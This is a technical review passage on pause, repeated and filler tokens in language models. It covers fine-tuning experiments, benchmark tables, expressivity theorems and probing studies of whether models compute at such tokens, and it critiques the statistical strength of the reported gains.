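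*Personality Latents* (2026) builds that test into training. It gives a frozen language model a vector for each person and requires that vector to explain the person's writing better than another person's vector does, by a set margin. This amounts to training for a content effect, though that effect can also grow because the wrong vector does more harm.

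## Pause tokens and repeated tokens added during fine-tuning

Unlike the latent variable of a text autoencoder, a pause token cannot carry information about the text, so it can help only by giving the model more positions to compute in or by changing what the model learns during training. Results from experiments with pauses and repeated tokens range from large gains to large losses, and few of these experiments show whether the model uses the extra positions.

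### How a pause token enters the input

Goyal and colleagues put a fixed number of pause tokens between the question and the answer during fine-tuning. The pauses share one learned embedding, so they differ only in their position and in the information they receive through attention.

Suppose ten pause tokens sit between the question and the answer. The loss mask excludes the loss at the first nine, because the token after each of them is another pause. At the tenth, the model has to predict the first token of the answer, so it can't skip that pause entirely. But it can still attend to the question from there and ignore the other nine. It predicts the rest of the answer at the answer's own positions, where it can ignore all ten.

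Pretraining text has no marked answer, so Goyal and colleagues inserted pause tokens at random positions during pretraining. These tokens made up about a tenth of each 2,048-token sequence.

### Pauses in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both

Goyal and colleagues pretrained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with and without pauses. They then fine-tuned each version with and without pauses on nine tasks, for four combinations in total. The table shows the larger model's scores, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for 10 and 50 pauses.

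| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
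| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 29.9 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model beat ordinary training on eight of the nine tasks. With pauses only in fine-tuning, which takes less compute if you already have a pretrained model, most differences were small. Scores on GSM8K and WebQuestions fell, although the WebQuestions runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 4.4 points with ten pauses) that the drop may be noise. Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for ordinary training and reused them for the other three combinations, which may have slightly lowered the pause models'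 scores.

The largest gain, on SQuAD, came mostly from using pauses in fine-tuning. Pretraining with pauses but fine-tuning without them raised the score by only 2.0 points. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model with pauses raised it by another 17.5 points.

Goyal and colleagues also changed the number of pauses at test time. The model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning got much worse when they removed all the pauses, so it depended at least on their presence. The model with pauses only in fine-tuning was less sensitive to their number. Halving the pauses usually made little difference, but with none it did worse than a model fine-tuned without pauses. The same pattern would appear if the model used the pauses only as a separator, because the separator's length wouldn't matter. Unfamiliar input could also explain the drop at zero pauses. Blocking the pauses' attention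 to the question, as described earlier, would show whether the model computes anything at the pause positions.

Placing the pauses before the question instead of after it doesn't provide a simpler version of that test. A language model's positions normally can't attend to later ones, but in these fine-tuning runs all the tokens before the answer could attend to one another in both directions, so a pause at the front could still attend to the question. With pauses in both stages, front placement scored 44.0 on SQuAD, compared with 55.9 for pauses at the end and 36.4 without any.

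Goyal and colleagues suggest that pretraining with pauses mattered so much because ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and fine-tuning doesn't overcome this. The number of pauses seen in training may also explain the difference. Pretraining exposed the model to roughly 20 billion pauses, while fine-tuning on GSM8K with ten pauses per question exposed it to 3.2 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The four combinations can't separate these explanations, because pretraining is both earlier and longer than fine-tuning. Model size may matter too, since the smaller model improved on six tasks rather than eight and didn't improve on SQuAD.

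### Repeating every token of ordinary text

The repeated-token experiment tested whether a short fine-tuning run could teach existing models to use extra positions on ordinary text. The experimenter used LoRA to train two small and two larger base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. In the training text, the experimenter followed each token with a copy of itself, so "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown". The copies added no information, and the loss on them was masked.

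The measure was bits per character, which converts the loss on the real tokens from nats to bits and divides it by the length of the original text:

$$\text{bits per character}=\frac{\text{total loss on real tokens in nats}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of characters}}.$$

A loss of 2.8 nats per token, with four characters per token, is about 1 bit per character. Unlike loss per token, bits per character can be compared between models that split text into tokens of different lengths. The calculation must leave out the copies, because a model can predict a copy almost perfectly. Counting them as tokens would reduce the average loss per token by about half without any improvement on the real text.

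As a control, each model was fine-tuned on the same kind of text without copies. This text came from SlimPajama, an open dataset chosen because it resembles pretraining data. The test set also included news articles, company filings, podcast transcripts and forum posts from after the models' training data ended. The control models performed about as well as the original models, so the change of text alone had little effect.

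Before fine-tuning, the copies made the models much worse. Fine-tuning brought the loss back to about the original level, where it stayed except for a marginal improvement in one of the larger models, from DeepSeek. Rare symbols, Greek letters and words such as "wait" worked less well than copies. Training the models to predict the copies also worked less well.

A model can return to its original loss without learning to use the extra positions. In the doubled text, the copy is the last token before the next real one, so the model makes its prediction there. It only has to treat the copy as it would have treated the original token and ignore the repetition. This would bring the loss back to its original level but no lower. The experiment measured only the loss, so it can't show whether the models learned to do this.

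One of the experimenter's suspicions was that extra positions don't help unless they add sequential steps. The results of Goyal and colleagues count against this as a general rule. Their pauses add no sequential steps, because every position passes through the same layers in parallel, but they still helped models pretrained with pauses. However, a passage with a question may give a model more useful work to do in parallel than ordinary text does, and an average over all tokens can hide a gain on a few.

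LoRA may be part of the cause, but it probably isn't all of it, since Goyal and colleagues trained all the weights and still got mixed results when they added pauses only during fine-tuning. It is harder to tell whether short training was a cause, because a falling learning rate may have flattened the loss curve, as a commenter on the post noted. The level at which the loss flattened is more informative than the flattening itself. A falling learning rate could have stopped the four models at any distance from their original loss, but they stopped close to it, as they would if they ignored the repeated tokens. The loss might still drop in a longer run at a constant learning rate.

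This informal result from one set-up is evidence that a modest LoRA run doesn't easily teach a model to benefit from repeated tokens, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to.

### Pauses at low-confidence positions

Later studies report gains from fine-tuning alone when the pauses are placed inside the answer. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) places them using the model's own probabilities. In each training step, the method runs the model on the correct answer and finds the five tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability. It inserts one pause before each of them, then trains on the result with the pauses masked from the loss. The extra forward pass adds about a third to the compute for each step, if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward one.

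The table compares this method with others on GSM8K, on AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and on MBPP (short Python programs).

| Model and method | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 51.63 | 40.15 | 14.0 |
| Phi-2, pauses after the question | 52.38 | 41.43 | 10.4 |
| Phi-2, low-confidence pauses | 56.33 | 43.38 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.84 | 62.46 | 32.2 |
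| Phi-3 Mini, pauses after the question | 79.45 | 63.22 | 29.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, low-confidence pauses | 78.62 | 62.82 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.04 | 70.71 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, pauses after the question | 63.83 | 72.18 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, low-confidence pauses | 66.86 | 69.96 | 14.0 |

According to the abstract, the method "consistently outperforms" ordinary fine-tuning, but it scored higher in only six of nine comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. Only Phi-2, the smallest model, improved on all three tests. On the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Phi-2's gain of 4.7 points is well above that, but Llama's gain of 1.8 points is not.

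Badly placed pauses lowered scores far more than well-placed pauses raised them. Adding a pause after every word, an idea from Herel and Mikolov's "thinking tokens", lowered all nine scores. On AQUA-RAT, the three models then scored between 17% and 20%, about the same as guessing among five options. This placement is the closest to the repeated-token experiment, in which the models also gained little or nothing.

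Kim, Kim and Thorne explain their gains by arguing that an unfamiliar pause makes the next token harder to predict, which raises the loss on hard tokens, so the model learns more from them. The training loss was higher than in ordinary fine-tuning, even without counting the pauses. But the effect on the gradient should be modest, because a hard token's gradient is already close to its maximum. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of $-\ln p$ with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. If a pause lowers $p$ from 0.10 to 0.05, the loss rises from 2.3 to 3.0 nats, while the gradient rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. The pause may still change which weights receive the gradient.

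Their other tests don't fit well with the idea that pauses provide room for computation. Putting several pauses in a row at each of the five places lowered accuracy, and longer rows lowered it further. Removing the mask, so that Phi-2 had to predict the low-confidence pauses as well, lowered its GSM8K score from 56.33 to 47.15.

### Masked pauses between reasoning steps

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) place one masked pause at each boundary between reasoning steps or lines of code, a method they call masked boundary pause training. They argue that pauses change how fine-tuning alters the model, so that it forgets less of what it knew. They motivate the method with two small experiments.

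#### Forgetting an old task

The retention experiment uses sequences of eight numbers from 0 to 36, each computed from the one before:

$$x_{t+1}=(a_t x_t+b_t)\bmod 37.$$

A fixed list of coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ defines a task. Kim and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on one task until it was more than 99% accurate, then trained copies of it on a second task with different coefficients. One version received the plain numbers, and the other received the numbers with a masked pause after each one. Over eight random seeds, both learned the new task almost perfectly. On the old task, the loss rose to about 6 nats without pauses and about 1.5 with them.

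Guessing evenly among 37 numbers gives a loss of 3.6 nats. The model without pauses had a higher loss than that on the old task because it gave high probability to the new rule's answers.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the pause also worked as a label for the new task. Kim and colleagues scored the old task without pauses in both versions, but scored the new task with pauses in the pause version. Sequences from the two tasks can start with the same number, and the tasks' rules usually give different second numbers. Without pauses, the two inputs are identical at this first step, so a model that has learned the new answer must get the old one wrong. With pauses, the model can give one answer when a pause follows the number and another when it doesn't. Some of the retention must come from this label, and scoring the new task without pauses would show how much of the new skill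 depends on it.

The size of the effect also varied. In a repeat that continued to a third and fourth task, the losses on the first task after training on the second were 5.76 and 2.74 nats, a ratio of about two rather than four. After the fourth task they were 8.83 and 6.04 nats, both well above the loss from blind guessing.

Kim and colleagues add a theoretical guarantee. An old prediction survives if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest change in any token's score. Let $\Phi(r)$ be the share of old predictions with a lead above $r$, and let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the change during ordinary fine-tuning. Then

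$$\text{retained (ordinary)}\ge\Phi(2\delta),\qquad \text{retained (pauses)}\ge\Phi(2\beta\delta),$$

where $\beta$ is small if inputs with a pause pull on the weights in different directions from inputs without one. With $\beta$ below 1, the guarantee for pauses is stronger, though a stronger lower bound doesn't prove that the model retains more. The condition also has a cost that the theorem leaves out. The more separately the model treats inputs with pauses, the less of the new skill should carry over to inputs without them.

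#### What the model stores before a pause

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 synthetic mathematics problems in which every step ends with a whole number. They then trained linear probes on the final-layer state at the full stop that closes each step. The values are the probes' accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Answer of this step | Answer of the next step |
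|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.075 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Masked pauses | 0.282 | 0.104 |
| Pauses included in the loss | 0.270 | 0.094 |

They interpret this to mean that the model no longer has to predict the first word of the next step at the full stop, so it can store information there that later positions need. The probes can't show this because they read the final layer, whose state affects only the prediction at its own position. Later positions draw on the outputs of earlier layers. When the mask removes the full stop's prediction from the loss, nothing in training depends on the final-layer state there. The probe result may reflect useful information in earlier layers, but it could also mean that the last layer stopped replacing the number with a guess at the next word. Copying the earlier-layer states at the full stop from one problem to another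 would test whether later steps use them.

#### Benchmarks

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned six models on about 83,000 mathematics examples, with an average of 16 pauses in each. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked boundary pauses | Gain over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.36 | 51.38 | 53.85 | 2.47 |
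| Qwen3-4B | 56.48 | 61.32 | 63.26 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.80 | 64.46 | 66.14 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.24 | 27.06 | 33.39 | 6.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.26 | 43.94 | 46.20 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.29 | 46.70 | 51.05 | 4.35 |

All six models' average scores improved, but the average gives a very small test the same weight as large ones. Scores on AMC23, a set of competition problems, mostly move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a test of 40 questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, four more correct answers on AMC23 account for 2.0 points of the 2.47-point average gain. Without AMC23, its average gain is 0.6 points. MATH gives better evidence because it is much larger. Pauses raised every model's MATH score, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. On GSM8K, four models improved and two got worse. Gains on code ranged from 0.4 to 2.5 points across four models.

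The evidence that pauses protect general ability comes mainly from Qwen3-1.7B. After mathematics training, its average score on five general benchmarks was 50.25 with pauses and 47.13 with ordinary fine-tuning. But for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the two smaller Llama models, the average was 0.15 to 1.04 points lower with pauses.

Retention also explains only part of the mathematics gain. Kim and colleagues counted which GSM8K and MATH problems Qwen3-1.7B solved before and after training. After training with pauses, it still solved 90.0% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 89.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also solved 41.1% of the problems it had previously failed, compared with 38.2%. These figures imply that newly solved problems account for about 1.3 points of the 1.7-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

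#### Where the pauses stand

The placement comparison used the same number of pauses for each method. The first two columns of scores are for Qwen3-1.7B, and the last is for Qwen3-8B.

| Placement | Mathematics, 1.7B | Code, 1.7B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.38 | 65.17 | 64.46 |
| After the question | 50.53 | 66.60 | 67.09 |
| Random | 49.71 | 65.34 | 64.23 |
| Before low-confidence tokens | 46.36 | 66.90 | 66.01 |
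| Step boundaries, masked | 53.85 | 67.70 | 66.14 |
| Step boundaries, in the loss | 51.29 | 64.88 | – |

Boundary placement was best on both subjects for the smaller model, and on mathematics for most of the others. With Qwen3-8B, pauses after the question did better than boundary placement, but the two methods were level when AMC23 was excluded. The low-confidence method lost 5 points on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, although it had earlier produced gains with Phi-2. The model, the data and the number of pauses all differed, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate, but it suggests that the method's benefit is fragile.

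Liu and colleagues included the pauses in the loss in a 2026 method that marks the ends of sentences, and this removed the gain. A model that has learned to predict pauses will also produce them in its own answers, so models trained with and without pauses in the loss probably differ at test time as well as in their training signal.

### Gains without pauses at test time

The benchmark models may have been tested without pauses in their input. A tester can add pauses after the question, as Goyal and colleagues and Kim, Kim and Thorne did. Pauses inside the answer are harder to add because the answer doesn't exist yet. With masking, the model never learns to produce a pause, and every unmasked prediction teaches it to choose an ordinary token instead, so the answer will contain almost no pauses unless a program inserts them during generation.

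Kim, Kim and Thorne write that the training effects of low-confidence pauses persist without the pauses at inference, but their description of the benchmarks doesn't specify whether the input included them. They do say that in a further experiment with reinforcement learning, the model wrote its answers without pauses, and the pauses appeared only in the calculation of the weight updates. The average score over four mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.31 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.40 for Qwen3-4B.

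If the test input has no pauses, the whole gain over the matched control run comes from training. Whether the model would use a pause, ignore it or treat it as a separator can't affect the score. A gain from training with pauses is therefore not evidence that a model computes anything at them.

The mask could make training with pauses helpful even when the pauses are absent at test time. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the first word of the training solution's next step at the full stop that ends the previous step. With a masked pause in between, it learns to make that prediction at the pause, and the full stop gets no target. Without the pause at test time, the model must make the prediction at the full stop, where fine-tuning has put less direct pressure on it to copy the training solutions. Its predictions there should then stay closer to the original model's.

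Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B agree with this. The entropy of the next-token prediction is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. At step boundaries on GSM8K, it was 0.500 before fine-tuning, 0.278 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.365 after training with pauses. Averaged over all tokens, it was almost the same in the two fine-tuned models, at 0.189 and 0.192. Higher entropy at the start of a step might help the model find a better route to the answer, but nobody has shown that it causes the gain.

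The three-effect formula could separate the effects of training with pauses from the model's use of them here, because correct written solutions already contain the step boundaries. The tester would measure the loss on the solutions' ordinary tokens in the pause-trained model with and without pauses, and in the matched control without pauses. The tester would block the pauses' attention to the earlier text instead of swapping them.

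The same distinction matters for the comparison of pause placements. Kim and colleagues may have tested every model without pauses. If so, the model trained with a row of pauses after each question was tested on an unfamiliar input, and Goyal and colleagues found that removing such pauses can cause a steep drop in performance. The lower score for this placement on the smaller model would then be weak evidence of how well the model could have used the pauses.

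## Filler tokens and the training signal they need

Filler tokens, such as the same row of dots after every question, carry no information about the question, and neither do pause tokens. But filler tokens are ordinary text, so anyone can add them to a prompt without training a new vocabulary entry. In early experiments, models had to learn to use filler, which took an unusual kind of training data. More recently, several large models have answered better with filler despite having no training aimed at using it.

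### Wider computation, not longer chains

Each layer of a transformer uses only what the layer below produced, at the same position or at earlier ones. If a model computes a result in layer 20 at one filler dot, the next dot can use it only from layer 21 on. The number of layers therefore limits the length of any chain of steps, however many dots stand between question and answer. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model writes an intermediate result as a word, which then enters at the bottom layer. The LessWrong post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers larger and written reasoning to adding more layers.

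A reply to the post qualifies this. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes four consecutive steps, each needing 20 layers at a single position. The steps need 80 layers in total, more than the model has. If the model can spread each step over several dots and finish it in 15 layers, all four steps fit. Filler can therefore help with a problem that looks serial if the shortest possible chain of steps fits within the model's layers.

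### What the expressivity theorems prove

An expressivity theorem describes what a model could compute with the best possible weights. The theorems about filler compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of layers, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of the input length $n$. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a given number of their inputs are 1. Parity, the function that tests whether the number of ones in the input is odd, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

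London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that blank tokens enlarge the set of functions a transformer can compute. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- Each number inside the model has a fixed count of bits, and values that are too large stay at the maximum.
- The length of the vectors grows in proportion to $\log n$.
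- The number of blank tokens can grow as any power of $n$.
- The weights and position encodings can be chosen separately for every input length.

Under these assumptions, transformers compute exactly AC⁰ with blank tokens and only part of it without them. In the construction, each blank token represents one gate or one wire of a circuit, and the position encodings store which gates are connected. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies the gates' values to the wires, and the second adds up the wires that enter each gate. Transformers without blank tokens can't compute all of AC⁰ because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate them, and some functions in AC⁰ need larger circuits.

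The theorem becomes weaker when the assumptions change. If one efficient procedure has to generate the weights for all input lengths, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and a number of blanks that grows faster than any power of $n$. If the precision grows with $\log n$, transformers with blanks compute exactly TC⁰, but nobody has proved that transformers without blanks compute less. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC⁰ with a different construction, in which $n^k$ blank tokens hold every combination of $k$ positions in the input. Their model uses idealised attention, which averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results depend little on the type of attention or the width of the model.

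With $n = 100$ input tokens and $k = 3$ positions, $n^k$ is a million, so these theorems don't show that a hundred dots will help a real model. They also don't cover whether gradient descent can find the right weights.

### Synthetic tasks that filler made solvable

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on problems chosen to suit parallel computation. The main task, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. The list 15, 42, 53, 08 is a positive example because 15, 42 and 53 give $1+4+5=10$ and $5+2+3=10$. A list of 12 strings has 220 triples to check.

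Filler allows a parallel solution. Each dot attends to two strings and computes their sum, such as $15+42=57$. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third string brings its sum to zero, as 53 does here. The answer position then checks whether any dot has a match.

Pfau and colleagues used four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters, starting from random weights. They trained the filler models on an equal mixture of dots and written chains of thought, then tested them on dots alone. They trained the models without filler for five times as many passes through the data.

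| Task | No filler | Filler | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM with 12 strings | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

A score of 66% on 3SUM is close to guessing. With only six strings, the models learned the task with or without filler, so filler made a difference only when the problem became too large for one position. In 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but the strings are transformed and only the last token reveals how. The filler in this task repeated the transformed strings with dots in between, so it varied between questions. The scores for this task are the best of five runs, and always giving the most common answer would score 63%.

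The filler models also had an advantage in training, because half of their examples spelled out intermediate steps. For 2SUM-Transform, Pfau and colleagues trained a model without filler on a mixture that included such examples, and it did worse than a model trained only on direct answers. Examples with intermediate steps therefore don't explain the gap on that task.

To find out whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained with 184 dots on lists of 14 strings, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This roughly fits the parallel solution, because there were about twice as many dots as pairs. The retrained layer might have been solving the problem itself, so they repeated the test on a version of 3SUM that is easy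 enough to solve without filler. There the retrained layer was fully accurate with 2% of the dots, so accuracy depended on many dots only when the model needed filler to solve the task.

### Why ordinary chains of thought were not enough

Models trained only on dots and answers failed to solve the task. On lists of 14 strings, their accuracy stayed at about 71% from all three random starting points, about the same as models without filler. This was a failure of optimisation, because the same architecture solved the task with dots after training on the mixture. A better solution existed, but training on dots alone didn't find it. It is unknown whether the models were at a saddle point or in a local minimum.

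The written chains helped because they listed the pair sums one by one. Fourteen strings make 91 pairs, so each chain supplied dozens of separate targets (dense supervision), while a true-or-false answer supplies only one. The answer alone provides little training signal to a model with no useful dots, because a dot that computes one pair sum hardly changes the model's output until later layers have learned to use it. In the same way, each of the toy model's two weights slowed the other's learning.

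Dense targets were not sufficient, though. Pfau and colleagues also mixed the dots with chains that solve 3SUM more as a person would, finding a triple whose first digits add up to zero before checking the next digit. These chains have many targets too, but in eight of nine runs the models still couldn't use the dots. In the ninth, on lists of ten strings, the model scored above 95% with all its dots and 93% with a tenth of them, so it probably made little use of the dots.

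The sum of two strings depends only on the question, so a position that has learned to compute it can do so whether the tokens before it are written sums or dots. But a step in a serial chain depends on an earlier result, which the model reads from the text. Replacing that result with dots removes the later step's input. A serial chain can also contain more steps than the model has layers. Most explanations people write are serial, so a model trained on them learns a procedure that it can't transfer to filler.

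London and Kanade ran into the same obstacle with parity. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and none did better than chance when the loss covered only the final answer, with or without blank tokens. The models needed a label at every position. With one blank per input bit, the label at blank $j$ was $t_j=1$ if at least $j$ of the bits were ones and $t_j=0$ otherwise. Every label depends directly on the input, and together they give the answer:

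$$\text{parity}=t_1-t_2+t_3-t_4+\cdots$$

Three ones, for example, give $1-1+1=1$, which means odd. With these labels, the models with blanks learned parity on much longer strings than the models without blanks, whose accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models without blanks were trained on different labels, the parity of the bits so far. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last position sees the whole string.

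Designers can also remove the targets gradually. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a schedule that replaces the first $k(1-2^{-(t-1)})$ of $k$ written steps with padding at stage $t$. With 16 steps, padding replaces 0, then 8, 12, 14 and 15. In the proof, each stage trains one more layer, so the model never has to learn the whole hidden computation at once.

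### Large models that benefit without special training

Pfau and colleagues cited tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with immediate answers. They expected this to change if training text happened to contain enough parallelisable reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in a LessWrong post that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without written reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues, he later found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

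*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compares 13 models. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer either immediately or right after the numbers from 1 to 100. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. The table shows accuracy without and with the counting sequence for some of the models.

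| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

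None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points from filler tokens on nested arithmetic, though four of them gained 3 to 7 points on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on nested arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%.

Baherwani and colleagues measured their largest gain, 30 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, but this result is not reliable. When asked to write filler first, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, which may have left the easier problems. They could measure this bias with Opus 4.5, because its interface let them write the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% when it wrote the filler and they discarded the outputs with reasoning, but 57.0% when they supplied the filler.

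#### The choice of filler and prompt

Baherwani and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and random numbers. For Opus 4.5, almost every kind helped, and counting helped most. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the effect depended on how many solved examples were in the prompt. The kinds that did the most harm without examples gave the best results with five or ten. At 100 tokens of filler, the average gain across all 17 kinds was 0.9 points without examples, 1.6 with two, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. These averages estimate the size of the effect more reliably than the best of 17 noisy results.

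Filler can also lower scores for reasons that have little to do with computation. Animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points. After the animal names, the model wrote very long outputs instead of short answers. Brauer and colleagues saw a milder effect in DeepSeek V3, which scored about ten points lower when they scrambled a counting or alphabet sequence than when they kept it in order.

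### Failed attempts to train the benefit

If some models benefit from filler, others might be taught to. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-235B on filler sequences that Opus 4.5 had generated for arithmetic problems, followed by the answers. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on counting sequences or ellipses, and computed the loss on the whole output or only the answer. Some runs used all the problems, and others used only those that Opus had solved with filler.

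In every version, Qwen's accuracy improved equally with and without filler. In the three-effect formula, this is a training effect with no presence effect. The numbers from 1 to 100 look the same whatever Opus computes while it processes them, so copying them teaches Qwen only to count. The result is similar to Pfau and colleagues' failed runs with dots and answers, although Qwen is thousands of times larger than their model and was already pretrained.

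Reinforcement learning doesn't require Qwen to copy anything. The researchers trained all of its weights on multiplication, with 32 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. An attempt earned a reward $R$ of 1 for the exact product and 0 otherwise. Each answer then received the weight

$$A=\frac{R-\bar R}{\bar R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 32 attempts are right, each right answer has a weight of 7 and each wrong one a weight of −1. The filler tokens themselves had a weight of zero, which works like a loss mask. Problems on which all attempts failed gave no signal and dropped out of the batch. The method could therefore strengthen a use of filler that already led to some right answers, but it had no way to point out a missing step.

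Over 114 training steps, accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. The researchers then tested whether filler still helped on 10,000 problems. Accuracy was 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers they supplied and 73.30% with random numbers the model wrote. The standard error of these differences is about 0.6 points, so the test could have missed a one-point gain but not a ten-point gain like the one in Opus 4.5.

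Training changed which filler the model wrote. On multiplication, the model settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words within about 30 steps. This preference doesn't seem to reflect a lasting benefit, because the NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

Neither method supplied targets for intermediate results at the filler positions. The failures are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that such targets matter, but they don't show that dense, parallelisable supervision would work in a model of this size. It is also unclear why other large models benefit from filler tokens without such supervision. Training on ordinary text may lead models to store information at every position for later positions to use, and large models may also do this at dots. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the pretraining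 data.

### Does the model compute in the filler?

A gain from filler suggests that the model works on the question while it processes the filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues looked for this work in Qwen3-235B, first using a task where the model counts the variables in a piece of code. Animal names as filler helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little, so they copied the internal states at the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in performance. The share fell to 54% at layer 50, and from layer 70 on the copied states slightly reduced performance.

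At layer 0, the filler positions have hardly had a chance to process the question, so copying their states is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. This makes the layer 0 result less informative than it looks. The results at later layers show when the difference between the two fillers stops mattering for the answer. The experiment compares two kinds of filler, not two problems, so it can't show that the states contain anything about the particular problem.

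Linear probes give some evidence that the model's states over filler tokens carry information about the answer. From the average state over the filler at layer 75, a probe predicted the right answer 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe reached 56.0% without filler. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

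They then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, this time on multiplication without solved examples. Counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% with normal attention and to 60.7% with blocked attention. The log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.630 with normal filler and by 0.641 with blocked filler, so access to the question gave the filler no measurable benefit. A second set of runs had a much lower baseline of 41.8%, which suggests some unreported difference in set-up, but showed the same pattern, with 47.2% for normal filler and 48.8% for blocked filler.

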